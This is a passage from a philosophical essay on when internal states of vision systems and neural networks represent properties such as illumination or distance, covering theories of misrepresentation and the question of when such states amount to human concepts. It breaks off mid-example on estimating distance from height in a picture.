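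The test can fail for uninteresting reasons. If the experimenter measures the state inaccurately, the cue will still help her predict the response, because it helps correct her measurement. Hunger might also affect several responses at once, making them rise and fall together. The state with eight values passes the test automatically because its value reveals which cues are present, so the result matters most for a state with fewer values than there are combinations of cues. The experimenter can also check by intervening on the state. If she holds it at one value, the cues should stop affecting the responses. If she changes it, all four responses should change as they do when a cue changes it.

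### One state for the light in a room

Procedure A's intermediate value and procedure B's highest luminance both have many uses in the narrower sense, because each affects the judged shade of every surface in the scene. Having many uses in this sense is therefore no more reason to think that A's value represents the light than that B's does.

Suppose A also reports how strongly the room is lit, and uses its intermediate value to do so. B could give the same report by dividing its highest luminance by 0.9, without using the result to judge shade. In both systems, the judged shade of a surface and the reported light would depend on the highest luminance, much as in Koffka's idea of a common cause. A second use is therefore not enough to establish that A's intermediate value represents the room's lighting.

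Other evidence about the light makes a larger difference. Take the earlier scene of two surfaces with reflectances of 0.45 and 0.3 under 100 units of light, where A gets only 50 units for the light from the luminances of 45 and 30. Now add a sensor that points at the lamp and correctly indicates 100, and let A give the sensor a weight of 0.8 and its old calculation a weight of 0.2. The intermediate value becomes

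0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90.

A then assigns the two surfaces reflectances of 45 / 90 = 0.5 and 30 / 90 = 0.33, much closer to the truth than the earlier 0.9 and 0.6. It reports 90 units of light in the room. If it also switches on a second lamp whenever the value is below 80, it now correctly leaves that lamp off. When somebody covers the sensor, A goes back to its old calculation and the value falls to 50. A then assigns both surfaces higher reflectances, reports 50 units of light and switches on the second lamp.

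This value is no longer the highest luminance rescaled, because multiplying it by 0.9 gives 81, while the brightest patch in the scene has a luminance of 45. It is now a better candidate for an estimate of illumination because two very different kinds of evidence affect it and it affects three outputs as such an estimate should.

A programmer could give B the same abilities by connecting the sensor separately to the calculation of shade, the report and the lamp switch. With two sources of evidence and three uses, B would then need six links and A five, a difference of only one. The difference would be clearer if the sensor turned out to be faulty. Reducing one weight in A would correct all three outputs, but the enlarged B would need three changes. If only one were made, B might judge the surfaces correctly and still report the wrong light.

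The evidence from human vision mostly counts against the idea that vision uses one estimate both to correct appearances and to report what the viewer sees. In Rutherford and Brainard's chambers, changing the surround of a patch changed its lightness but not the perceived illumination. The size–distance paradox of the horizon moon is similar evidence against a single estimate of distance. Vision could use separate estimates for appearances and reports, but each would then have fewer uses and so less support from this condition.

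### Systems without a separate part for each meaning

A neural network trained on Evans's language might have no unit or group of units dedicated to representing a. Training could spread what the network learns about John over most of its connections, so that damaging some of them would make it slightly worse at all 100 sentences without removing any particular ten. Davies's requirement would then seem to put the network in the same class as the list speaker, which would be strange if the network also understood combinations it had not been taught.

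The common cause does not need its own part of the network, however. In the earlier example of two answers spread over two units, an experimenter could change one answer without changing the other by setting both units together. She could look for a similar direction in the network's activity for a, and shift the activity along it from its usual value for a to its usual value for b. If the ten sentences about John then all come to be about Harry, and sentences with other names keep their meanings, one state is a common cause of the network's understanding of those ten, even though no single part of the network contains it.

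To avoid a contrived result, she should find the direction using some of the sentences with a and test it on the rest. It may work for eight sentences out of ten and disturb a few others. Serving many uses is then a matter of degree, as it probably is in brains too. If no direction works, the network may still generalise well, but a theorist has no grounds for saying it has a state that represents John. The same applies to a network that corrects for the light but has no direction in its activity that changes the judged shade of every surface together.

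Flachot and colleagues trained the network DeepCC for a single task, identifying surface colours, so it could meet the condition only in the narrower sense. A value for the illumination could have served its judgements of many different surfaces, but the network made no separate judgement of the room's light that could have used the same value.

### What the shared state is about

A shared state also need not concern the property the theorist has in mind. Crispin Wright made this objection to Evans and Davies. All ten sentences about John contain the letter "a", so a single state behind the speaker's understanding of them might respond only to that letter, and other processes might connect the letter with John. Miller replied that if a theory must give the right meanings for sentences, it is a theory of meaning, whatever terms its axioms use. His reply seems a good defence of the theory,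 but it leaves open whether the state concerns the letter or the man. More varied evidence would help. If the language had a second name for John, a state that responded only to the letter "a" would play no part in understanding sentences with the other name.

Chimpanzee researchers disagree over the same difficulty. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, accept that chimpanzees form concepts of regularities in behaviour, but deny that also attributing concepts of mental states to them explains anything more. *Snipping or Editing?* recounts their argument that a chimpanzee that reads minds must also read behaviour, since it has no other access to what its rival sees. A theorist who posits a state for "the dominant sees the food" must therefore also posit rules about behaviour, and Sober points out that the rival hypothesis lets her do without the first state.

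Both sides can appeal to simplicity because they count different things. Defenders of mindreading, such as Whiten, count the separate rules that one state replaces, while Povinelli and Vonk count the variables between cue and response. But the state that joins three cues to four responses could equally well be a category of behaviour, such as "the dominant has been oriented towards the food". Such a category would give the same seven links, the same proportions among the twelve effects and the same result in the test of independence.

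Whiten's requirement that the situations look different makes the sceptics' position somewhat harder to defend, because the more varied the cues are, the harder it is to find anything they share apart from what the dominant has seen. A sceptic can still reply, as the comment in the *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly* describes, that if an animal can track something by a configuration of visible cues, it represents that thing only as that configuration. On this view, procedure A with its lamp sensor has no estimate of the light. Its 90 would stand for 0.8 times the sensor's reading plus 0.2 times the highest luminance divided by 0.9, and it is exactly right as a value for that mixture, although the light in the room is 100.

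## Which property the state is about, and how it can be wrong

We cannot tell whether a state is wrong until we know which property it is about. Procedure A's value of 90 was 10 per cent too low for the light in the room, but exactly right for the mixture that produced it.

### Properties that vary together

Suppose a camera runs procedure A, without the lamp sensor, and points at a white wall on clear mornings. As the sun climbs, the light on the wall gets stronger, so the highest luminance in the image and the signal from the brightest pixel both increase with the time of day. A's intermediate value therefore carries information about all three.

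Intervening on the value does not show which property it represents. Doubling it halves every reflectance that A assigns, which is the right change whether the value stands for the strength of the light or for the highest luminance. On clear mornings the value could also stand for the hour, since the strength of the light differs from hour to hour.

Fodor raised a related difficulty in 1987 for theories on which a state represents whatever causes it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes this disjunction problem as the problem of explaining how a state can have a definite content when other things also cause it by mistake. For example, people often see faces in electrical outlets. Baker and colleagues suppose that an area of the brain responds to outlets exactly as it does to faces. If the area represents whatever it carries information about, it represents "a face or something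 face-like", and it is right both times. We can call its response to an outlet a mistake only if we assume that the response has a particular purpose, such as identifying other people.

In the same way, A's value of 100 could mean "either 100 units of light and a white surface, or 200 units of light and a mid-grey surface". It would then be correct in both scenes.

### Harding's test for error

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity in a network represents a property. The activity must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activity must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory, not a complete definition.

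The third criterion can be tested. Suppose that BERT, a language network, has learned to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". One explanation is that an internal state marks "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, an experimenter changes the state so that probes classify the word as a noun, without changing anything else that probes can detect. If the network then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the original state misrepresented the word. A state can misrepresent a word's part of speech only if it carries information about parts of speech.

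In the scene whose brightest surface is mid-grey, the light is 100 units but A's value is 50, so A gives the darker surface a reflectance of 0.6. If the experimenter changes the value to 100, A gives the correct reflectance, 0.3. This seems to favour illumination as what the value stands for, because if it stood for the highest luminance, 50 would already be correct, since it is exactly 45 / 0.9. But the test gives the same result for procedure B, where changing the highest luminance from 45 to 90 also produces the correct answer.

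But the change improved the answer only because we took A's task to be finding the reflectance. If its task were to grade surfaces relative to the brightest one in view, which is always set at 0.9, 0.6 would have been right and the change would have made the answer worse. Harding stipulates the task and accepts that the resulting notion of representation is relative to it.

The intervention also changes other information, because a probe for the highest luminance would now read 90 instead of 45. Harding allows that when an experimenter cannot change the information about one property without changing the information about another, there may be no fact of the matter about which of them the state represents.

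### Biological function

A heart that fails to pump blood is defective because pumping blood is its function. Teleological theories of content try to explain error in a similar way, by deriving the norms for mental states from functions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*).

Dretske, whose notion of information Hatfield used, added the idea of function to that notion in the 1980s. On his view, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it misrepresents when it fails to indicate it. Both evolution and learning can give a state such a function. If a state comes to control a movement because it carries information about food, its function is to indicate food.

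One of Dretske's own examples shows how hard it is to say what a state's function is. Some bacteria in northern seas contain tiny magnets that align them with the earth's magnetic field. The field slopes downwards there, so they swim away from the surface, where the oxygen would kill them. A bar magnet can send them up to the surface instead. We could say that the bacterium's magnet then misrepresents the direction of safe water, or that it correctly represents the direction of the local magnetic field. The two directions coincided throughout the bacteria's evolution, so we can't tell which one the magnet represents from the fact that such magnets survived.

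The same problem would arise if procedure A had evolved in an animal. If the animal's ancestors nearly always had something white in view, the highest luminance and the illumination would have risen and fallen together, and natural selection would have favoured a state that tracked either. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* gives this kind of indeterminacy as the main objection to such accounts.

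According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Karen Neander holds that a perceptual state has content when its function is to be reliably produced by certain features of the environment. Toads, for example, snap at small, long things that move like worms, including strips of cardboard. In *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, Orlandi (2026) gives "moving wormlike stimuli" as Neander's view of what the toad represents. On this view, a toad that snaps at cardboard has not misperceived it, even though cardboard isn't food.

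Procedure A also works normally in a room with no white surface. Harding notes that theorists like Neander usually deny that an unsuitable environment causes misrepresentation. On that view, A's value of 50 would be correct for the highest luminance, and it would be false only if something broke, such as a damaged pixel that registered 45 as 60.

This would make the value about something proximal, the light at the eye. Neander wanted to avoid such results, so she pointed to an asymmetry. The toad's visual system responds to the moving thing by responding to the image, not the other way round. Similarly, A responds to the light by responding to the highest luminance. But the same argument seems to extend beyond the light. Outdoors, the strength of the light depends on the height of the sun, so A also responds to the sun's height by responding to the light.

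Dretske gave a different reply, which seems to me more promising for illumination. He considered animals that can detect the same thing in several ways and learn new signs of it. When the set of cues is fixed, a sceptic can always say that the state represents some mixture of them, as with A's lamp sensor. But if A could also learn that drawn curtains mean weak light, and later that a humming generator means strong light, the mixture would change with every lesson while the value still followed the light.

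A separate objection is that a state can serve its purpose without being accurate. Baker and colleagues point out that an animal may benefit from an alarm that is usually false, because running from nothing does little harm and staying near a predator can be fatal. The alarm seems to do its job even when it is wrong. Functional theorists can reply that a state may perform its function only rarely. The alarm survived because of the few occasions when a predator was there, so its content is still that a predator is near.

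Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin object more generally that these theories explain only a relation to the world that falls short of content. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, take this objection to require that content be capable of being true or false, and that it distinguish between descriptions of the same thing, such as "water" and "H₂O". A state could fail the second requirement and still be wrong about the light.

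### What explains success

Nicholas Shea also relies on function, but he ties content more closely to explaining what a system achieves. As Harding describes his theory, a task function is something a system does robustly because selection or learning has stabilised it. A state represents a property if its correlation with that property directly helps to explain how the system performs the task. According to Orlandi, Shea holds that the toad's state represents "nutritious flying objects", since toads survive by catching food.

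Suppose that learning has stabilised procedure A as a way of judging reflectance. A divides each luminance by an intermediate value, which gives the correct reflectance when that value equals the illumination. The time of day matters to A's success only because it affects the illumination. A gets the intermediate value from the highest luminance, but it can track the highest luminance perfectly and still give the wrong reflectance, as in the mid-grey scene. The intermediate value therefore represents the illumination, and a value of 50 misrepresents it.

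By the same reasoning, procedure B's 45 seems to be a false value for the illumination, in different units, because B gets the right reflectance when its highest luminance equals 0.9 times the illumination. But B's success can also be explained by two other facts: surfaces under the same light have luminances in the same ratio as their reflectances, and the brightest surface is usually white. On this explanation, 45 is a true value for the luminance of the brightest surface, and B's mistake is to assume that this surface has a reflectance of 0.9.

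This supports Egan's objection that Shea's account contains an unrecognised pragmatic element. In a reply to his reviewers in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea answers that content depends on the relations that figure in an unmediated causal explanation, and that people may choose which success to explain but not which relations explain it. This reply is fair when one explanation is clearly more direct than its rivals. For procedure B, neither explanation seems more direct, so Shea may have to accept that the content is indeterminate.

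Theories based on history also have an odd consequence. In one thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and produces an exact copy of a living person. This "Swampman" has the same internal organisation as the original but no history of selection or learning. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Shea accepts that the copy would not immediately have settled representational content. These theories also imply that if somebody typed procedure A by accident, its first wrong answer could not be a misrepresentation. This is easier to accept for a short program than for a copy of a person who seems to see his surroundings.

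### Burge's requirement of constancy

The philosopher Tyler Burge denies that biological function supplies the standard, because he thinks usefulness and accuracy are different kinds of success. His 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity* distinguishes perception from merely registering stimulation. A bacterium that swims towards light has a state that varies reliably with the light striking it, and this state is biologically useful. But we can explain the bacterium's behaviour completely without saying that the state represents anything.

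Burge takes constancy to be the mark of perceptual representation. A perceiver must be able to pick out a property of something in the environment as the same, even when the stimulation it causes changes greatly. The resulting perceptual state can itself be wrong, because something without that property could have caused the same stimulation.

The outputs of both lightness procedures have some constancy, because they stay the same when only the light changes. A's intermediate value has much less constancy, because replacing a white surface with a mid-grey one halves it even if the light stays the same. By Burge's criterion, both outputs are therefore better candidates for representing reflectance than A's intermediate value is for representing illumination. The lamp sensor makes the intermediate value a better candidate, because the same change of surface then lowers it only from 100 to 90.

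A critic can object that even the output depends only on stimulation. B gives the same output in strong and weak light because the ratio of two luminances stays at 1/3, which is a feature of the light at the eye. Constancy might then be only sensitivity to a more complicated proximal property. A camera that adjusts its colours automatically also has a kind of constancy, but few people would say that it perceives.

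Burge relies on vision science's explanations, which relate perceptual states to things in the world, and doesn't use constancy to define representation in simpler terms. His defender can add that human vision often reaches the same result from very different patterns of stimulation, which may share no proximal feature simple enough to explain that result. This reply is good for distance, because vision has many cues to distance, but weaker for surface shade. Gilchrist's subjects gave the same judgements of shade without the cues to the lamp's direction, so their judgements may have depended mostly on comparisons of luminance, as B's do.

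### Egan's gloss

These theories all try to find the content that a state really has. Egan thinks there is no such fact to find, at least about distal properties such as illumination. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, she claims that treating a state as a representation does not presuppose any special relation between the state and what it is about. She also claims that the same kind of state could have had a different content, or none, and that theorists attribute content for practical purposes.

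Egan accepts computational theories of vision. She takes such a theory to describe the causal organisation of a mechanism by the mathematical function it computes. In Marr's theory, for example, an early stage of vision takes in the intensities at points in the image and computes the rate at which they change across the image, which helps to locate edges. The inputs and outputs represent the function's arguments and values, which Egan calls their mathematical content. The theory also describes the algorithm, the neural machinery, and the facts about the normal environment that make the computation useful, which she calls the ecological component.

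The mathematical function for procedure A is the same as for procedure B. The ecological component adds that most scenes contain something white, so the highest luminance is usually about 0.9 times the illumination. Together these explain why A usually gets the reflectance right and why it fails without a white surface. Egan calls the statement that A estimates the illumination a gloss, an informal description that connects the theory with the ability we wanted to explain.

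A gloss also lets us sort A's results into accurate ones and mistakes, but only relative to that gloss. Egan's example is a frog whose internal state correlates with several things. A theorist may choose flies to explain the frog's place in its environment, frog food to explain its survival, or small dark moving things to explain how the mechanism works. Similarly, a psychologist might describe A's 50 as an underestimate of the light, while a programmer looking for a fault might describe it as the correct highest luminance in other units. For Egan, neither description is the one true account of what A represents.

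In the discussion that followed, a commenter objected that theorists already rely on an interpretation when they choose an ability to explain and call it a prey-catching mechanism. Egan agreed that they first describe the ability in terms of content, but denied that their explanation must also refer to content. This seems logically right, since we can ask how a calculator adds and answer only in terms of voltages.

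### The realist reply, and what evidence could bear on it

Realists hold that representations are genuine parts of the mind and that their contents do not depend on anyone's interests. Orlandi argues that Egan infers too much from indeterminacy. Even if we can't say exactly what the toad's neurons represent, they may still represent something, and some choices of content may be better than others. The mechanism, the rest of the system and the environment all limit the plausible contents. For instance, the same pressure gauge can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, but the altimeter in an aeroplane can still have a determinate job.

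In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies argue against the other half of Egan's view, that the vehicles are real although their distal contents are only a gloss. Neuroscientists can't tell which signals are vehicles just by looking at a brain. They search for activity that correlates with something they think it might represent, and revise their ideas about the activity and its content together. Mace and Roskies conclude that content is part of the theory itself.

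Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that theorists want a theory to hold even in environments where the gloss that helped them construct it would not apply. Mace and Roskies allow that a finished theory might be able to describe the brain in purely causal terms. Their argument is strong evidence that neuroscientists need content to make discoveries, but weaker evidence that the resulting explanations need it. Michael Kirchhoff criticises Egan from the opposite side in *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, arguing that computational models are idealised, so we should not be realists about the mathematical contents or the vehicles either.

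Burge and Rescorla defend a more thorough realism. They hold that vision science classifies perceptual states partly by what they represent, so removing content would remove part of the science. *Reifying Representations* (UC Irvine, 2018), the announcement of a talk by Rescorla, describes a mental representation as an abstract type that marks the exercise of a representational capacity. This doesn't require a picture or sentence in the head. Two animals could share a capacity to represent distance even if one used the horizon and the other used the angle between its eyes. Classifying the animals' states by mathematical function would separate them, because the two computations take different inputs.

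The dispute is therefore partly about which classification supports better generalisations. Heemskerk, in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends the explanatory role of content by modelling neural activity as an intermediate state that carries information about the environment to later systems. An experiment could test whether people have such a state for distance. Suppose observers wear glasses that change the angle at which their eyes converge, and practise reaching for objects until they are accurate. If their judgements of size and their walking then improve by matching amounts without further practice, a single state for distance would explain why. If they had to relearn each task separately, that explanation would fail.

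Such a result could refute a particular realist claim, but it would threaten Egan less. She could describe the improvement as a change in one variable that normally correlates with distance, and treat "distance" as the best gloss. A deflationist might even do without truth and falsity. According to UC Irvine's *Deflationist Cognitive Science* (2024), Sanchez Gomez proposed replacing them in computational explanations with notions based on indication. The realist would have to find a generalisation about perceptual error that no account based on correlations and causes could match, and it is not clear what that would be.

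### Whether training sets the standard

In an example from *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an image classifier may represent dogs or only fluffy-looking things. Training seems to offer a clearer standard than evolution does for deciding which. It adjusts a network's connections to reduce the loss, a number that measures how bad the network's answers are. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* presents this as a form of artificial selection, in which a set of connection strengths gets its function from its role in reducing the loss. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) likewise takes the idea that function explains content and extends it from animals to AI systems.

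However, many networks are trained on more than one objective. BERT first learned to fill in missing words, and researchers can then train it further to judge grammar. Harding points out that this makes it harder to say which process gave a network its task. It is also unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt, which doesn't change the network's connections, should count as such a process.

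Even a single training objective sets a standard only for a network's answers. The colour constancy networks had to identify the surface of an object, and nobody compared their internal states with the true illumination. If one of these networks had a state that tracked the illumination, training would have preserved it only because it helped to identify surfaces, so any standard for that state would have to come from that task.

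The standard might then differ from the one a theorist expects. Suppose a lamp puts 100 units of light on an object and a nearby wall reflects another 10 units onto it. If the object's surface has a reflectance of 0.4, its luminance is 44. A network that divides this by 110 gets the right reflectance. If an experimenter changed the network's 110 to 100 to match the lamp, its answer would worsen to 0.44. By Harding's test, the value of 110 did not misrepresent the light. At most, it represented the light arriving at the object, not the light coming from the lamp.

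Two internal errors can also cancel out. Suppose a network's value is always 20 units too low in the evening, and a later layer adds 20 in the evening before using it. The network gives the same answers and has the same loss as one whose value is accurate, so we can't determine from the objective alone whether the first value is false.

The training objective may also fail to settle whether a network is wrong in scenes unlike those in the training set. If every training scene contained a white surface, a network could reduce its loss equally well by following the illumination or the highest luminance. In a room without white, a network that follows the highest luminance would be wrong if its task is to find the reflectance of any surface. If its task covers only scenes like those in training, the objective doesn't determine whether its answer is wrong. The designers may have intended the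 wider task, but then the standard comes from their intentions and not from the training alone.

### Descriptions that remove the errors

Geiger and colleagues raise a further problem for any attempt to find errors by matching a network to an algorithm. Suppose circuit M describes a network almost perfectly and includes a variable for whether two faces have the same expression. Given one pair with different expressions, the network enters the state it normally enters when the expressions match, and gives the wrong answer. It is natural to say that the network misrepresented the pair.

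But a theorist can write a second algorithm, with a variable that means "these faces match, or they are that one unusual pair". This algorithm predicts the network's behaviour perfectly, so it is the more accurate description, but it also implies that the internal state was correct. A more exact description can turn every error into a correct response to some other property. Geiger and colleagues conclude that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we have a reason to prefer some descriptions to others that may be more accurate.

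One possible reason is that "these faces match" is simpler than a rule with an exception, and simpler algorithms may be better guides to new cases. This is a good reason to count the unusual pair as an error. But simplicity doesn't help show that procedure A misrepresents the light, because "the highest luminance divided by 0.9" is also simple and describes A's value exactly.

The other reason is that a larger system may treat the wrong answer as a mistake and tend to correct it. Geiger and colleagues relate this to work by the philosopher Cameron Buckner. The simpler algorithm would then be an ideal that the network moves towards, even if the network never fits it perfectly.

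Correction can distinguish the two lightness procedures. Suppose A and B are used in a workshop where the palest surface is always mid-grey, with a reflectance of 0.45, and each can adjust its constant of 0.9 when it is given the true shade of a surface. Under 100 units of light, both first assign the darker surface a reflectance of 0.6. After correction, both lower the constant to 0.45 and assign the correct reflectance, 0.3.

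A uses the constant to compute its intermediate value, so that value changes from 45 / 0.9 = 50 to 45 / 0.45 = 100, the true illumination. Learning has corrected the value as if it had been a false value for the illumination. B, by contrast, applies the constant after comparing luminances, so its highest luminance stays at 45, and it now computes 0.45 × 30 / 45 = 0.3.

This is a better reason than the programmer's label for saying that A underestimated the light and B mistook a grey surface for a white one. But this reason depends on how A learns. If A had halved its final answers instead of changing its constant, it would also have given 0.3, and its intermediate value would still be 50.

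## When a represented property counts as a human concept

Suppose procedure A corrects its constant, so that its intermediate value represents the strength of the light and can misrepresent it. A can only divide by this value, while a person who has the concept of illumination can use it to wonder whether the light was stronger yesterday, work out that a second lamp would help, or deny that the moon is bright enough to read by. Hatfield held that having a concept means having it connected with other concepts, but he did not say how many connections are enough. Other philosophers have proposed more definite requirements.

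### The Generality Constraint

In 1982 Gareth Evans argued that thinking that an object a is F takes two separate abilities, thinking of a and understanding what it is to be F. The thinker could also use the first to think that a is G, and could apply the second to other objects. Anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can therefore also think that a is G and that b is F. Evans called this the Generality Constraint. For example, a child who can think that the door is far away and that the lamp is broken can also think that the lamp is far away.

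Philosophers disagree about how strict the constraint should be. *The generality of particular thought* argues against a strong version and defends a weaker one. The range of combinations certainly needs some limit. A person who can think that the door is far away and that seven is a prime number may be unable to make sense of the thought that the door is prime, and this hardly shows that she lacks either concept.

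But a very narrow range would make the constraint too easy to meet. Many networks produce a depth map, which gives a distance for every point in an image. The map recombines its elements freely, since it can pair any distance with any point. However, every combination has the form "the thing at this point is this far away", and none is about anything out of view.

Some representations of quantity do not recombine freely even with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) cites Jacob Beck's argument that this makes rough representations of magnitude nonconceptual. Suppose an animal can tell a distance of 10 metres from 15, and 11 from 16, but not 10 from 11. It can represent a bush at 10 metres as nearer than a tree at 15, and a rock at 11 metres as nearer than a fence at 16, but not the bush as nearer than the rock. A person with no better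 eyesight could still think that the bush was nearer than the rock, and could measure the distances to check.

### States that are cut off from most inference

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, asks where a state's information can go. He distinguishes beliefs from "subdoxastic" states, which help produce beliefs but are not beliefs. One of his examples comes from the vision scientist Béla Julesz, who showed each eye a pattern of random black and white dots. When the two patterns were identical, people saw no depth. When he shifted a section of one pattern sideways, that section appeared in front of or behind the rest. Something in the visual system must register the shift, but people can report only the depth.

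Suppose the state that registers the shift carries the information that a dot is displaced by a certain amount on the left retina. A scientist could also come to believe this, perhaps from an instrument or a colleague, and could combine it with anything else she believes. If she thought such a displacement meant a faulty projector, she would conclude that the projector was faulty. The subdoxastic state carries the same information, but it leads only to a few beliefs about how things look, and probably no belief could produce it by inference. Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because almost any belief can help lead to almost any other.

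He makes the same point about grammar. Suppose a linguist believes that if people's speech follows a certain rule, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Even if the part of her own mind that processes language stores the rule, she would not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken unless she also came to believe that speech follows it. That might take years of research on sentences she has understood since childhood.

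Stich's other mark of belief is that people can normally become aware of what they believe and report it. A state can have one of these marks without the other. In experiments by E. H. Hess, men looked at two nearly identical photographs of a young woman, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. They found her more attractive in that one but could not say why. Some might have noticed the pupils if asked. Even so, a man who registered the pupils in this way and also believed that her earlobes were enlarged would be unlikely to infer that several of her features were enlarged.

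The philosopher Gilbert Harman, whose account of inference Kiefer uses, thought that inference in vision begins with the stimulation of the retina and that inference relates only beliefs. He was therefore willing to say that perceivers believe these first data. Stich agrees that vision may involve inference at this level, but denies that inference relates only beliefs. His view undermines part of Hatfield's argument, because if Stich is right, a state that represents the light could be a premise without being a belief, and perhaps without involving the concept of illumination.

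Isolation is a matter of degree. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that the states people express in words are less sophisticated than they seem, and that non-verbal states are more sophisticated than they seem. People often fail to connect two things they believe, so the lack of an inference that people also miss should not stop a visual state from counting as a concept.

### A distance that only guides the arm

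A state could represent distance and still be useless for thinking about distance. For example, a simple robot has a variable d, which gives the distance in centimetres to whatever its camera is pointing at, and the robot extends its arm by that amount. d is 50 when the camera points at a cup and 70 when it points at a jug. If the camera has the wrong lens, d is inaccurate and the arm misses. The robot also uses d to set the speed of the arm and the moment when the fingers open.

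Each new value of d replaces the last one. While the camera points at the jug, nothing in the robot stands for the distance to the cup, so the robot can't compare the two distances or remember either.

An engineer could add a memory that stores "cup, 50" and "jug, 70". The robot could then subtract one distance from the other and find that the jug is 20 centimetres farther away. If the memory also held the length of a string, 60 centimetres, the robot could work out that the string would reach the cup but not the jug. The engineer might also let people tell the robot about distances its camera hasn't measured, such as that a box behind the door is 90 centimetres away.

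Each addition makes the stored distances a better candidate for a concept, because the robot can combine them with objects that are out of sight, with lengths and with what people say. No single addition is obviously the one that turns them into a concept. But a state can have many uses without working as a concept does. d had several uses before any of the additions, and controlling ten more movements with it would not have helped the robot compare the cup with the jug.

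### Content without concepts

Many philosophers would say that the robot's d already represents distance before the engineer adds the memory, but nonconceptually. A state has nonconceptual content if it represents the world but whoever is in the state need not have the concepts a theorist uses to describe what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several arguments that human perception has such content.

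A person who looks across a room sees the far wall at a definite distance, but she doesn't see that distance in units such as feet or metres. Christopher Peacocke argued that a purely propositional description of what she sees could not capture this.

People can tell apart many more shades of red than they have concepts for. John McDowell replied that a perceiver can think of any shade she sees as "that shade", so her concepts are as fine-grained as her perception. His critics object that a concept has to be usable again later, and someone who sees two slightly different reds side by side may be unable to say which is which when shown one of them moments later.

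A third argument, by Sean Kelly, concerns colour constancy. When part of a wall is in sunlight and part in shade, a viewer sees that the wall is the same colour all over, yet the two parts look different. If she thinks "that colour" about each part, she thinks of the same colour twice, so her thought leaves out the difference in how they look. Peacocke suggested that concepts of the illumination could capture this difference. This helps only if the viewer has such concepts, so Kelly's argument is harder to answer for animals and infants than for adults.

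An adult may also have a concept without using it to see, as Hatfield's example of the physicist suggests. *Concept Possession Isn't Good Enough* argues that we should ask whether a person must exercise a concept to be in a state, because merely possessing the concept tells us little about the state's content.

A concept can affect a perceptual state without being part of what the state represents. In a 2006 experiment by Hansen and colleagues, people adjusted the colour of a picture of a banana until it looked grey. They made it slightly blue, because a truly grey banana still looked yellowish to them. Their knowledge of bananas had influenced the colour they saw, but somebody who had never heard of a banana could see the same yellowish tint. A state can therefore have nonconceptual content without being isolated from concepts, although some philosophers have equated the two.

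### The view that concepts require less

On a much less demanding view, having the concept of an F means being able to tell Fs from other things and act on them appropriately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any evidence that an animal represents the world would then also be evidence that it uses concepts to do so. On this view, the original robot would have a concept of distance, and the fifth condition would add almost nothing to the other four.

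Psychologists disagree about whether infants have a concept of an object. In an experiment by Renée Baillargeon, infants who had got used to watching a screen swing through 180 degrees reacted when it seemed to pass through an object that should have blocked it. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke concludes from such work that infants have an early concept of an object and reason with it. Her critics reply that these expectations may belong to a specialised system whose representations are unavailable for other thoughts, in which case those representations do not satisfy the Generality Constraint.

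Both sides can accept the same observations, so they disagree partly about how to use the word "concept". But the two uses lead to different predictions. We can't infer from an infant's ability to track objects whether she could compare a hidden object with one she saw yesterday. If her representation also meets Evans's requirement, she should be able to think about the hidden object in other ways too.

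Researchers who study networks usually choose something in between. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, treats concepts as abilities and doesn't require consciousness or even mental states. But he expects a network that has grasped the meaning of "cat" to represent some connections, such as that cats are animals and usually have fur. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, emphasises the ability to apply a concept and to perform tasks with it. He notes that both abilities come in degrees. For example, a child may have learned to add positive numbers but not negative ones.

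### What makes a concept the human one

A network might have a concept by any of these standards without having a human one. Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. This definition sensibly lets human concepts change over time, since nobody had the concept of a smartphone a century ago. But it also makes "the highest luminance divided by 0.9" a human concept, because vision scientists can use it. So to find out whether a network has the ordinary concept of illumination, or of being far away, we have to compare its state with that particular concept.

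The easiest way to compare a represented property with a human concept is to check whether they apply to the same cases. For example, a state might be active for everything people call far away and for nothing else. But if the experimenter uses only ordinary scenes, many different concepts would pass this test. Räz explains why with a point borrowed from Quine. A network trained to recognise airfields and hangars may have a unit that responds to the part of the picture where people see an aeroplane. The network might be detecting aeroplanes or shiny tubes with horizontal bars. Pictures of unusual objects, such as a wooden aeroplane or a steel pipe with shelves, can distinguish the two possibilities.

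Two concepts could also apply to exactly the same things but support different inferences. People who think a town is far away expect the journey to be long and the town's lights to look faint, and they change their minds if they get there in five minutes. A state that supports none of these inferences differs from the human concept, even if it picks out exactly the towns that people consider far away.

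Finally, concepts can differ in grain, or how finely they divide things up. A network might distinguish 500 distances where people would say "near", "quite far" and "far away". This difference alone may not make the network's concepts non-human, because human concepts also vary in grain. Räz describes research on languages that divide the same set of colour samples into different numbers of named colours. We would not say that speakers of a language with few colour words lack human colour concepts.

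### "Far away" and height in the picture

Networks that judge distance from a single photograph show how a state can agree with people on ordinary scenes and part from them on unusual ones. Suppose a camera on a car is 1.5 metres above a flat road and points straight ahead, so the horizon runs through the middle of the picture. An object on the road at distance D meets the ground y pixels below the horizon. For a camera whose focal length is 800 pixels,

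y = 800 × 1.5 / D = 1,200 / D.

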